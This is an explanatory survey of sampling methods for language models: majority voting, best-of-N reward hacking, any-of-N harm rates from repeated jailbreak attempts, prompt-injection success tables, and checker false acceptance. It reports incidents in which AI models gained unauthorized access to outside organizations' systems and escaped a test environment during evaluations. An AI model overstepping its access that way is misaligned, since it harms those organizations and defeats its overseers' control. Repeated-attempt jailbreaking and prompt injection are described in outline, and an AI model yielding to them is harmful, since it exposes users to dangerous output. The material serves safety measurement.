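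| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions made worse | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, as expected on hard questions. If the correct answer has share p, a large vote raises accuracy by 1 − p when that answer is the most common and lowers it by p when another answer is. For example, suppose the correct answer has a 20% share on six questions, where a wrong answer is more common, and a 45% share on four others, where it is the most common. A large vote lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of the six and raises it by 55 points on each of the four, so average accuracy rises from 30% to 40%.

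How much this matters depends on the use. For someone who will ask each question only once and doesn't know which ones the model tends to get wrong, the average is what matters, and the vote improved it. Counting the questions made worse also gives a fall from 2% to zero the same weight as a fall of 47 points. But the average doesn't reflect the benefit of being able to ask again. A model that is right 20% of the time will probably produce the correct answer within a few attempts, and disagreement among those attempts shows the user that the answer is uncertain, whereas a large vote returns the same wrong answer each time.

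The study also weakens the claim that agreement among samples is evidence of correctness. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the leading answer was correct on 52.5% of the questions. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing and slightly lower than when its samples agreed least. Bahuguna also tried accepting the leading answer after eight samples if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise voting with all 64. This used about a third fewer samples and left accuracy almost unchanged.

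The models tested are small and don't reason at length, the question writers designed the wrong options to be tempting, and Llama was near chance to begin with. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models but couldn't evaluate them within the budget. With stronger models, a wrong answer may be the most common one on far fewer questions, but on those questions a vote still makes the correct answer rarer. Whether a system can recognize such cases and override the vote is a separate problem, as is how often different models make the same mistake.

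### Text, code and actions

Because a vote counts matching answers, Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Even numerical answers can be hard to match. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025), in *Iterative Deepening Sampling for Large Language Models*, point out that 1/√3 and √3/3 are equal but look different. If the software counts such forms as different answers, a correct answer with 40% of the votes, split evenly between two forms, loses to a wrong answer with 30%. Software can check pairs of answers for equality, but the number of pairs grows with the square of N, and the checking can take as long as generating the answers.

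Long texts need a different approach, such as Universal Self-Consistency, which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes. This method prompts the language model to read the candidates and choose the most coherent one. It works for essays, but it again relies on a learned judge, which might choose a bad answer because it is persuasive. Oh and Lee report in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* that earlier methods for long answers, including this one, lose accuracy on short ones. Their method converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and returns the response most consistent with the others.

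For code, a system can run every program on the same inputs and group those that produce the same outputs, treating them as the same answer even if their text differs. It then returns one program from the largest group.

Grouping changes which outputs count as rare. If a model expresses a correct explanation in twenty different wordings, each making up 1% of samples, grouping by meaning turns them into one answer with a 20% share, which can beat a wrong answer with 10%. Grouping can also hide a rare output inside a common one. Suppose 60% of the sampled programs behave identically on every test input, but one in sixty of these, or 1% of all samples, would delete a user's files on an input that nobody tested. The vote will almost always choose this group. If the system then returns a random member of the group, it returns a destructive program 1.7% of the time, compared with 1% without voting.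 In general, a rare output inside a winning group with share g becomes 1/g times as frequent. A single test input that triggers the deletion would separate the destructive programs from the rest, and the vote would then almost never return one.

The same thing can happen in an ordinary vote on final answers. The vote compares only the answers, so a solution with harmful text in its reasoning counts the same as any other solution that has the winning answer. A user sees the harmful text only if the system displays that solution.

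Voting is harder to apply to agents because their outputs are actions, such as editing a file or sending an email. A system can run several attempts in separate copies of the same environment and compare the end results, much as it does with code. But it can't send five versions of an email and count them afterward, so it can instead have the model propose the next action several times and carry out only the most common proposal. This suppresses a rare destructive action at every step, but it also blocks any plan that needs an unusual action. If the model proposes the necessary action 10% of the time and a more obvious one 60% of the time, voting over many samples reduces the chance of taking the necessary action from 10% to almost zero.

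## The case that choosing by score finds the scorer's mistakes

When answers are too varied for a vote, a system often uses best-of-N. Critics point out that an answer can get the highest score because it is very good or because the scorer overrated it. Each extra sample is another chance to draw an overrated answer.

### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction. Suppose twenty companies bid for the same piece of land, and their estimates of its value are right on average. The company with the highest estimate wins, but its estimate is probably too high, so it overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse. In best-of-N, each sample's score is its true quality plus some error. Even if the errors average zero over all samples, the winner's error tends to be positive, because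 a positive error helps a sample win.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of this effect. Suppose that quality and error are independent, that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that errors average zero. The expected quality of an output with a given score is then

average quality + (score − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e),

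where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, half of an output's lead in score is real and the other half is error. For example, let quality and error both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten samples then has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. The best of a thousand has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3.

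The score in this example is increasingly misleading, but drawing more samples still improves the result. For quality to fall, the highest scores must be less trustworthy than normal errors would make them. Rare outputs can have this effect. Suppose that one output in a thousand is worthless but exploits a flaw in the scorer and outscores everything else. The scorer ranks all other outputs perfectly, and their quality rises evenly from 0 to 100 with their score. Such a scorer ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The average quality of the returned output is nevertheless

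| N | Chance of returning a worthless output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 90 |
| 31 | 3% | 94 |
| 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37 |

Up to about 31 samples, the gain from choosing among ordinary outputs outweighs the risk of finding a worthless one. Beyond that, more samples barely improve the best ordinary output, while the risk keeps growing.

### An experiment with an artificial judge

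To test whether real scorers behave like this, researchers need to know the true quality of many outputs, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it.

To make the training data, the researchers had a language model with 1.2 billion parameters write pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and they marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one. They made 100,000 such comparisons and kept 10% for testing. They then ran best-of-N with each small scorer and looked up the gold score of the winner. They set the gold scale so that single samples have an average score of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

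As N grew, the small scorers' ratings of the winners kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning against the same small scorers produced a similar rise and fall.

To describe these curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far selection moves the system's outputs from the model's own, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Here, it is the average logarithm of the amplification over the outputs that the system returns. It is zero if selection leaves every output as frequent as before, and it grows as the system returns outputs that the model rarely produces.

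For best-of-N, the divergence follows from the density given earlier. An output at score quantile u becomes N·u^(N−1) times as frequent, and the logarithm of this is log N + (N − 1) log u. The average of log u over winners is −1/N, so

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With 1,000 samples this is 5.9, which corresponds to a typical amplification of about 370.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that this common formula is an upper bound, not an exact value. Suppose a model gives only two answers, each half of the time, and one always scores higher. Selection can at most double the frequency of the higher-scoring answer, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as more samples are drawn. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same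 output twice. For example, if no output has a probability above one in ten million, the error with 100 samples is at most 0.002. Long texts usually meet this condition, but one-word answers may not.

The experiment's main result holds despite the correction. Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence from N alone, so their curves still show correctly how the gold score changed with N. But the formula overstates how far selection moved the outputs for prompts with short, repetitive answers.

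### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score under best-of-N closely follows

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the scorer's mistakes pull it down. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

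The distance d grows very slowly with N:

| N | KL divergence | d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The decline is therefore slow too. If quality peaks at 100 samples, the formula implies that a system drawing 1,000 keeps about 92% of the maximum gain, and one drawing ten gets 86%. Quality would not fall back to the level of a single sample until about five million samples. If quality instead peaks at ten samples, the whole gain is gone by about 740. These figures are averages over many prompts, so a modest fall in the average could include a few very bad answers.

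With the training data held fixed, larger scorers had a smaller β and a higher peak, and both α and β changed smoothly with scorer size. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but scorers of every size needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, while training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

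The size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from selection. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

### What the highest scores contained

One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a scorer with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which is correct. With a hundred to a thousand samples, it chose an answer about a tornado. It rated the tornado answer at 0.90, against a gold score of −0.34, and the sponge answer at 0.23, against a gold score of 0.48.

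The example also shows a weakness of the experiment. With 30,000 samples, the system chose an answer about a pothole, and the gold scorer rated it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. The gold scorer was wrong here too, so a rising gold score doesn't always mean a better answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between a judge's labels and what people want, and that reward models may resemble each other in ways that make the results a poor guide to human judgment.

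The paper explains the results with two forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The first is the winner's curse with ordinary random error, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the small scorer's rating. Under the formula for normal errors, this alone can't make quality fall. The second, which the paper considers responsible for most of the fall, involves outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the scorer may have learned to reward length, and a search through thousands of samples will find answers that are long but not good. This explanation fits the smaller β of larger scorers, but the experiment did not test it directly.

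### One turning point and four patterns

Khalaf and colleagues define this failure generally and call it inference-time reward hacking, because it happens when a model answers prompts, not during training. For best-of-N, reward hacking occurs if there is some N beyond which true quality is lower, even though the average score and the KL divergence keep rising. They call the largest such N the hacking threshold.

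The scores alone can't reveal this threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that the scorer can rank the best-of-N output above a new single sample with a probability of up to N/(N + 1). With a thousand samples, that limit is 99.9%, whether or not true quality has started to fall. Finding the threshold requires a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings or a better scorer.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem is that, as N grows, the true quality of the selected output either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. Quality can rise and then fall when the best outputs score just below the top, because drawing more samples first moves the selection toward those outputs and then past them to higher-scoring but worse ones.

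However, the theorem as stated is too broad because it covers any bounded measure of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that quality under best-of-N has at most as many turning points as the curve of average quality against score quantile, so the claim is guaranteed only if that curve turns at most once. Suppose correct answers fill the quantiles from 0.90 to 0.95 and also the top 0.01% of scores, and all other answers are wrong. Accuracy then rises from 5% with one sample to 26% with 13, falls to 1.6% with 100, and rises again to 63% with 10,000. A developer who stopped testing at 100 samples would miss the later rise.

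With at most one turn, there are four possible patterns. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same four by a different route, for questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Their conditions are easy to interpret:

| Pattern, as Khalaf and colleagues name it | Which usually scores higher in a random pair | Which dominates the very highest scores |
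|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Correct answer | Correct answers |
| Reward hacking: a rise, then a fall | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
| Reward grokking: a fall, then a rise | Wrong answer | Correct answers |
| Immediate decline | Wrong answer | Wrong answers |

When N goes from one to two, the change in accuracy depends on how often the scorer ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Let p be the base rate of correct answers and w the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Two samples are both correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), so choosing the higher-scoring one gives an accuracy of p² + 2p(1 − p)w. This exceeds p exactly when w is above one half. With p = 30% and w = 80%, accuracy rises from 30% to 42.6%.

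For large N, accuracy depends only on the extreme upper tail of the scores. If wrong answers dominate that tail, accuracy approaches zero as N grows, even if the scorer ranks most pairs correctly. If correct answers dominate it, accuracy approaches 100%, but often much more slowly than with an errorless checker. For example, when the scores of both groups follow normal distributions, the failure rate falls roughly as a power of N rather than exponentially.

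### How often the decline appears

Khalaf and colleagues first illustrate reward hacking with an invented scorer. True quality is highest near the 92nd percentile of scores and falls to zero at the very top. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average true quality of the top-scoring output is 0.19 with one sample, rises to 0.68 with 12 or 13, and falls to 0.32 with 80.

They then used a language model to write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the summaries' true quality. To make a flawed scorer, they reversed the order of the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of these scores. The true quality of the summary chosen by best-of-N eventually fell as N grew. Even with only the top 5% reversed, a gentler selection rule, tuned with the true scores, beat best-of-N by about 10% from around 50 samples onward. Because they built in the flaw, the experiment shows how much damage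 errors among the top scores can do, but not how often real scorers have such errors.

Their last experiment is closer to practice. They trained scorers with 44 million parameters to imitate a larger reward model, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. In half of the training sets, they added random label errors to 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. They repeated each training run four times, which produced 32 scorers, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each.

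In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as N grew. This happened even without label errors, but it was more pronounced with them and with less training data. In other runs, quality fell from the start, so a single random sample was better than any amount of selection. In a few runs, quality fell or stayed flat at first and then rose at large N. These results show that reward hacking can arise without a deliberately planted flaw. But the scorers were very small, and true quality was again measured by another reward model.

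The paper's theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but one of its four patterns is steady improvement, so a turning point is possible rather than inevitable. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that best-of-N is optimal if the scorer ranks every pair of outputs correctly. The highest-scoring sample in any set is then the best one, so drawing more samples can only help. The same scorer can still work badly in reinforcement learning if its scores are too close together, because reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, depends on the size of the differences between scores.

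Gui and colleagues prove that drawing more samples never lowers the average quality of the selected output if outputs with higher scores are, on average, at least as good as those with lower scores. A scorer can make many mistakes and still meet this condition, as in the example with normal errors, though some kinds of error break it.

Real scorers rank outputs far from perfectly. Razin and colleagues trained five scorers to imitate a stronger reward model, and these correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs. Such accuracy figures are a poor guide to results at large N, because even the scorer in the first table, which is 99.8% accurate, makes the result much worse once N is large enough.

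Gui and colleagues' tests suggest that serious failures are uncommon at small N. Of 65 combinations of a task and a scorer, only six had outputs in the top eighth of scores that were worse than average, all of them in code generation. Only one of the 65 showed a clear rise and fall. But these tests used at most 32 samples per prompt. If a scorer wrongly ranked one output in a thousand above all others, such an output would be chosen about 3% of the time with 32 samples, compared with 63% with a thousand.

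## The case for counting every harmful output, not the typical one

Thousands of refusals don't undo a single answer that explains how to make a dangerous weapon. Some safety researchers therefore want developers to measure the any-of-N harm rate, which is the probability that at least one of N outputs is harmful, with N set to the number of times people are likely to ask.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) illustrate the scale of the problem with a service that answers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The service produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

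### What an average leaves out

Suppose researchers test two models on 100 dangerous requests, each for a different kind of harmful instructions. The first model always complies with one request and refuses the other 99. The second complies with each request 1% of the time. Both have an average harm rate of 1%, and with 100 samples per request, each produces about 100 harmful answers. But the first model has provided only one kind of harmful instructions, while the second has provided about 63.

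If the average harm rate over all prompts is p, the any-of-N harm rate lies between

p and 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The average rate of harmful outputs doesn't determine how likely a randomly chosen prompt is to produce at least one over repeated samples. For a given average, that chance is lowest when all the harm comes from a few prompts that always fail, and highest when every prompt has the same small chance of failing. If the average is 1% and each prompt is sampled 100 times, the chance can be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

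The any-of-N rate matters most when the first harmful output does most of the damage. People can copy and share instructions for making a weapon, so a second set for the same weapon adds little harm. By contrast, each insult to a different user does about as much harm as the last, so the expected number of insults matters, and the average rate is enough to calculate it.

A user who repeats a request until the model complies also applies a selection rule. The user acts as the checker and accepts only a harmful answer, so the selection probability equals the exposure. If the model complies once in a thousand attempts, the user needs a thousand attempts on average, and each refusal takes only a little time and money. A company that runs its own model can notice the repetition and close the account, but nobody monitors a model that the user has downloaded.

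This user still has to recognize a successful output. Anyone can recognize a threatening letter, but someone who needs technical instructions may not know which of several answers would work. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between harassment, where the text itself may be the harm, and help with a harmful activity, which may have to be correct and usable before it does any damage.

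### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Researchers had known for some time that repeated attempts can get past safety training. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported that leading models of the time answered a growing share of harmful requests as the number of attempts increased.

Angell and colleagues tested what happens when the same request is repeated. They gave five safety-trained open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test. They left out the jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. For each request, they generated one answer by always taking the most probable token, then drew 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1. A language model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

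| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On single answers, Olmo-3-7B failed on only one of the 313 requests. With 10,000 samples it failed on 56.

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so temperature could account for part of the rise. It can't account for all of it, because Angell and colleagues found that the share of requests with a harmful answer grew steadily as they drew more samples at the same temperature. The first column uses a common test method, which is to always take the most probable token. This method gives essentially the same answer on every run, so repeating the test doesn't reveal rare outputs.

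The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it gave them to more. Apparently, more requests could draw a harmful answer from Llama, but on some of those requests such answers were rarer. Qwen is therefore the safer of the two when a user is willing to ask each question thousands of times.

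A model with a very low failure rate on single answers can still fail on most requests, and this result carries over to commercial services. The exact percentages in the table don't, because the five models are small and the test ran them without the separate safety filters that many companies add.

### Agents act before anyone selects

Selection can still prevent harm when a system only writes text. If one of a hundred candidate answers is dangerous and the system deletes it, no user sees it. An agent's output also includes the actions it takes during a run, and deleting the record of the run doesn't reverse them.

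Suppose a tool runs eight agents in parallel on one task and keeps the best result. If each run has a 1% chance of deleting a shared database, there is a 7.7% chance that at least one will delete it. A good selection rule will almost never return that run's work, but the database will still have been deleted. The relevant probability is therefore the exposure, meaning the chance that any run causes the harm, and it rises with every added agent however well the system selects. Giving each agent its own copy of the files doesn't protect an email account or a payment system that all the agents can reach.

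Several incidents in 2026 show that a run can have real effects even when it is only meant to produce a test score. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

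Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

The rate of these incidents depends on which records are counted. Anthropic found the first three in about 141,000 records of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to security, and found no incidents of that severity beyond the four it already knew about, or one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the larger set includes so many other kinds of runs. The effect on the organizations whose systems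 the models entered is the same whichever rate is used.

### When the judge is wrong

The main objection to the any-of-N harm rate concerns how researchers measure it. People can't read millions of answers, so a program or another model judges them. If that judge sometimes flags a harmless answer by mistake, and its errors are independent, the exposure formula applies to these false alarms too. The share of harmless prompts that the test would count as failures is then:

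| Judge's false alarm rate per answer | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A judge that is right about 99.9% of harmless answers would still make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 63% of prompts if each prompt were sampled 1,000 times. Keeping this figure below 5% requires a false alarm rate of about one in 20,000. Confirming a rate that low would require testing the judge on about 60,000 answers known to be harmless and finding no false alarms.

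A judge's failures to flag harmful answers matter much less than its false alarms. Missing half of all harmful answers has the same effect as halving the base rate, and drawing twice as many samples makes up for it. As N grows, the any-of-N rate therefore becomes less sensitive to missed harm and more sensitive to false alarms.

Nguyen and colleagues show how large the disagreement between judges can be. They sent 50 harmful requests, with the wording unchanged, to Llama 2-7B and drew 100 answers to each at a temperature of 0.8. This is the default setting in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. They then judged the answers in three ways:

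| Judge | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A search for common refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with detailed scoring instructions | 0% | 50% |

The phrase search counts an answer as harmful if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. With a hundred attempts, every request received at least one such answer, but some of these were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request. The classifier judged one of the hundred answers, chosen by a separate scoring model, so its result also depends on that model's errors among the highest-scoring answers.

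One of the researchers also read answers by hand and informally estimated the success rate at about 42%. The estimate had no written criteria, but it agreed closely with Qwen3's judgments. The true rate is probably well below 100%, but it is still far above the 0% that all three judges gave for single answers. Judge errors explain much of the disagreement in this experiment, but probably not the whole rise. The model is small and dates from 2023, and the researchers ran the experiment only once.

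The results of Angell and colleagues are open to the same doubt, since they rely on one automated judge and 10,000 samples. However, the differences between models limit how much the judge's errors could explain. If it flagged harmless answers equally often for every model, false alarms could account for at most 17.9 percentage points of any model's total, because Olmo's entire total is 17.9%. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% would then have to be real. This reasoning fails if the judge errs more often on some models, such as those that start to comply and then write nonsense.

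False alarms also inflate the failure count less when they cluster on the same prompts. The formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to cause one. If a judge keeps making the same mistake about a few unusual prompts, only those prompts are wrongly counted as failures, even at a large N.

A practical remedy is to check the flagged answers again. With 313 requests and 1,000 samples each, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 313 false alarms, few enough for people to read. A request counts toward the any-of-N rate once one harmful answer is confirmed, so readers can move to the next request as soon as they find one. Anthropic searched 481 million records in two stages. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

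A search of this kind can miss a one-time incident altogether, because there is only one record of it to find. With repeated sampling, a missed harmful answer will probably have others like it among the thousands of samples. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of records with internet access, so the fourth incident came to light only in August.

### Reporting by number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the chance of at least one confirmed failure changes with the number of attempts. They found that the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse which of two attacks performs better. On one model, one attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 points when the researchers limited both to five answers per request. The limit also changed how the first attack searched.

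Anthropic already publishes figures of this kind for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. These tests can also avoid part of the judging problem, because a program can often check whether the agent carried out the hidden instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models:

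| System | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes.

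The attempts behind these figures can use different attacks, so a rise with more attempts reflects both the randomness of the model's answers and the variety of the attacks. The figures are therefore not strictly any-of-N harm rates.

The success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the rate over many. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Applying the exposure formula to 4.7% gives 99% for a hundred attempts, which is far too high because 4.7% is an average over targets of unequal difficulty.

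Another set of tests in the Fable 5.1 card shows how differently a safeguard can look under the two measures. An automated attacker, trained on the same scenarios that it later attacked, made 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did, with and without an added safeguard that inspects incoming material for hidden instructions:

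| Test and system | Successful attempts, without and with safeguard | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker, Opus 5 | 2.68%, 0.39% | 27, 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Opus 5 | 90.93%, 18.21% | 40, 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Fable 5 | 2.50%, 1.93% | 6, 5 of 14 |

(The rows show Opus 5 with its extended reasoning turned on. Older models answered some of the requests in place of the named ones, as they do in Anthropic's products, so the results describe whole systems.)

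Against the stronger attacker, the safeguard blocked about four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 5, but the attacker still broke every scenario at least once. The safeguard greatly reduces the risk from a single attempt but makes almost no difference to whether at least one of 200 attempts by this attacker succeeds.

Two hundred attempts may be too many for a realistic test. Anthropic calls the setup deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they will attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But Anthropic also points out in its system card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. The attacker then gets a thousand attempts even though each recipient's agent faces only one, so a realistic N depends on whose risk the test is meant to measure.

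When VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Meta's Llama models, only Anthropic's showed how attack success rates grew with more attempts. OpenAI's gave a single score for prompt injection, and Google had published no such score.

Anthropic doesn't do this for every kind of harm either. To test whether Claude refuses malicious coding requests, it ran 61 such requests ten times each and reported only the average, a refusal rate of 90.3% for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. The model therefore failed to refuse in about 59 of the 610 runs. Those runs could come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, so the share of requests that the model failed to refuse at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. Anthropic could calculate and report the actual figure from the runs it already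 has.

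## Can a correct minority answer be picked out?

Suppose nine of ten samples give one answer and the tenth gives another. A majority vote discards the tenth, but supporters of wide sampling want to keep it in case it is correct. A system needs evidence other than the count to select it. The system's chance of returning a correct answer is the probability that the samples include one, multiplied by the probability that the system picks it when they do.

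Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is correct, but not necessarily the chance that a selector will pick a correct one when it is available. This second probability is easy to overrate. In *GRACE* (2026), several AI agents write candidate answers to questions about data tables, and a selector picks one. A correct candidate was available in 77.6% of 263 decisions, and the selector chose one in 86.3% of those cases. But a random pick would have succeeded in 81% of the same cases, because most candidates were correct. Over all decisions, the selector was right 66.9% of the time and a majority vote 63.1%.

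### A rare answer needs a very strict checker

Suppose 0.1% of samples are correct, and a checker accepts every correct sample but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, it accepts the 10 correct ones and about 100 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted samples are correct. If it accepts just 0.01% of the wrong samples, it accepts about one wrong sample, and about 91% of the accepted samples are correct.

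On an easier problem, where half of all samples are correct, 99% of the samples that the same checker accepts would be correct despite its 1% error rate. Let τ be the share of correct samples that the checker accepts and f the share of wrong samples that it accepts. Acceptance multiplies a sample's odds of being correct by τ/f. In the first example, the odds start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 100 gives about 1 to 10. If a checker accepts every correct sample, most of the samples it accepts are correct only when f is below roughly the base rate.

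Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that returns a random accepted sample. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The system returns something unless the checker rejects all N samples, and what it returns is correct with probability a/s. Therefore

selection probability = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

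For a base rate of 0.1% and a checker that accepts every correct sample, this gives:

| N | Errorless checker | Accepts 0.01% of wrong samples | Accepts 1% of wrong samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 91% | 9.1% |

With the weakest checker, success stops improving after a few hundred samples, because more resampling doesn't change the share of accepted samples that are correct. Iyengar also proves that false acceptances lower the selection probability by at most N × f, so a checker works almost as well as an errorless one when N is far below 1/f.

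Wrongly rejecting correct samples matters most when N is small. Iyengar examined an AI agent that fixed software issues and a language model that judged its patches. With one attempt per issue, the agent solved 32.5% of the issues when the system used every patch, and 25.1% when it used only patches the judge rated 0.5 or higher. The judge rejected some correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

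### What passes the unit tests

The best-known measurements of false acceptance come from Stroebl and colleagues, who used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with unit tests. They used the original tests as the checker, then judged whether programs were actually correct with much larger test suites that other researchers had written later for the same tasks. They drew at least 200 samples per task and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. In one false acceptance, a program meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

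The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This share limits the accuracy that resampling can reach, however many samples are drawn. For many weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have brought these models up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

Iyengar used the same samples to calculate the share of each model's wrong programs that the original HumanEval tests accepted. This share was higher for stronger models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two papers' results are compatible because Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that are accepted, while the other paper's is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 5% of its accepted programs are then wrong.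 If a weak model is right 10% of the time and only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. The weak model's percentage is higher because it writes far more wrong programs and far fewer correct ones.

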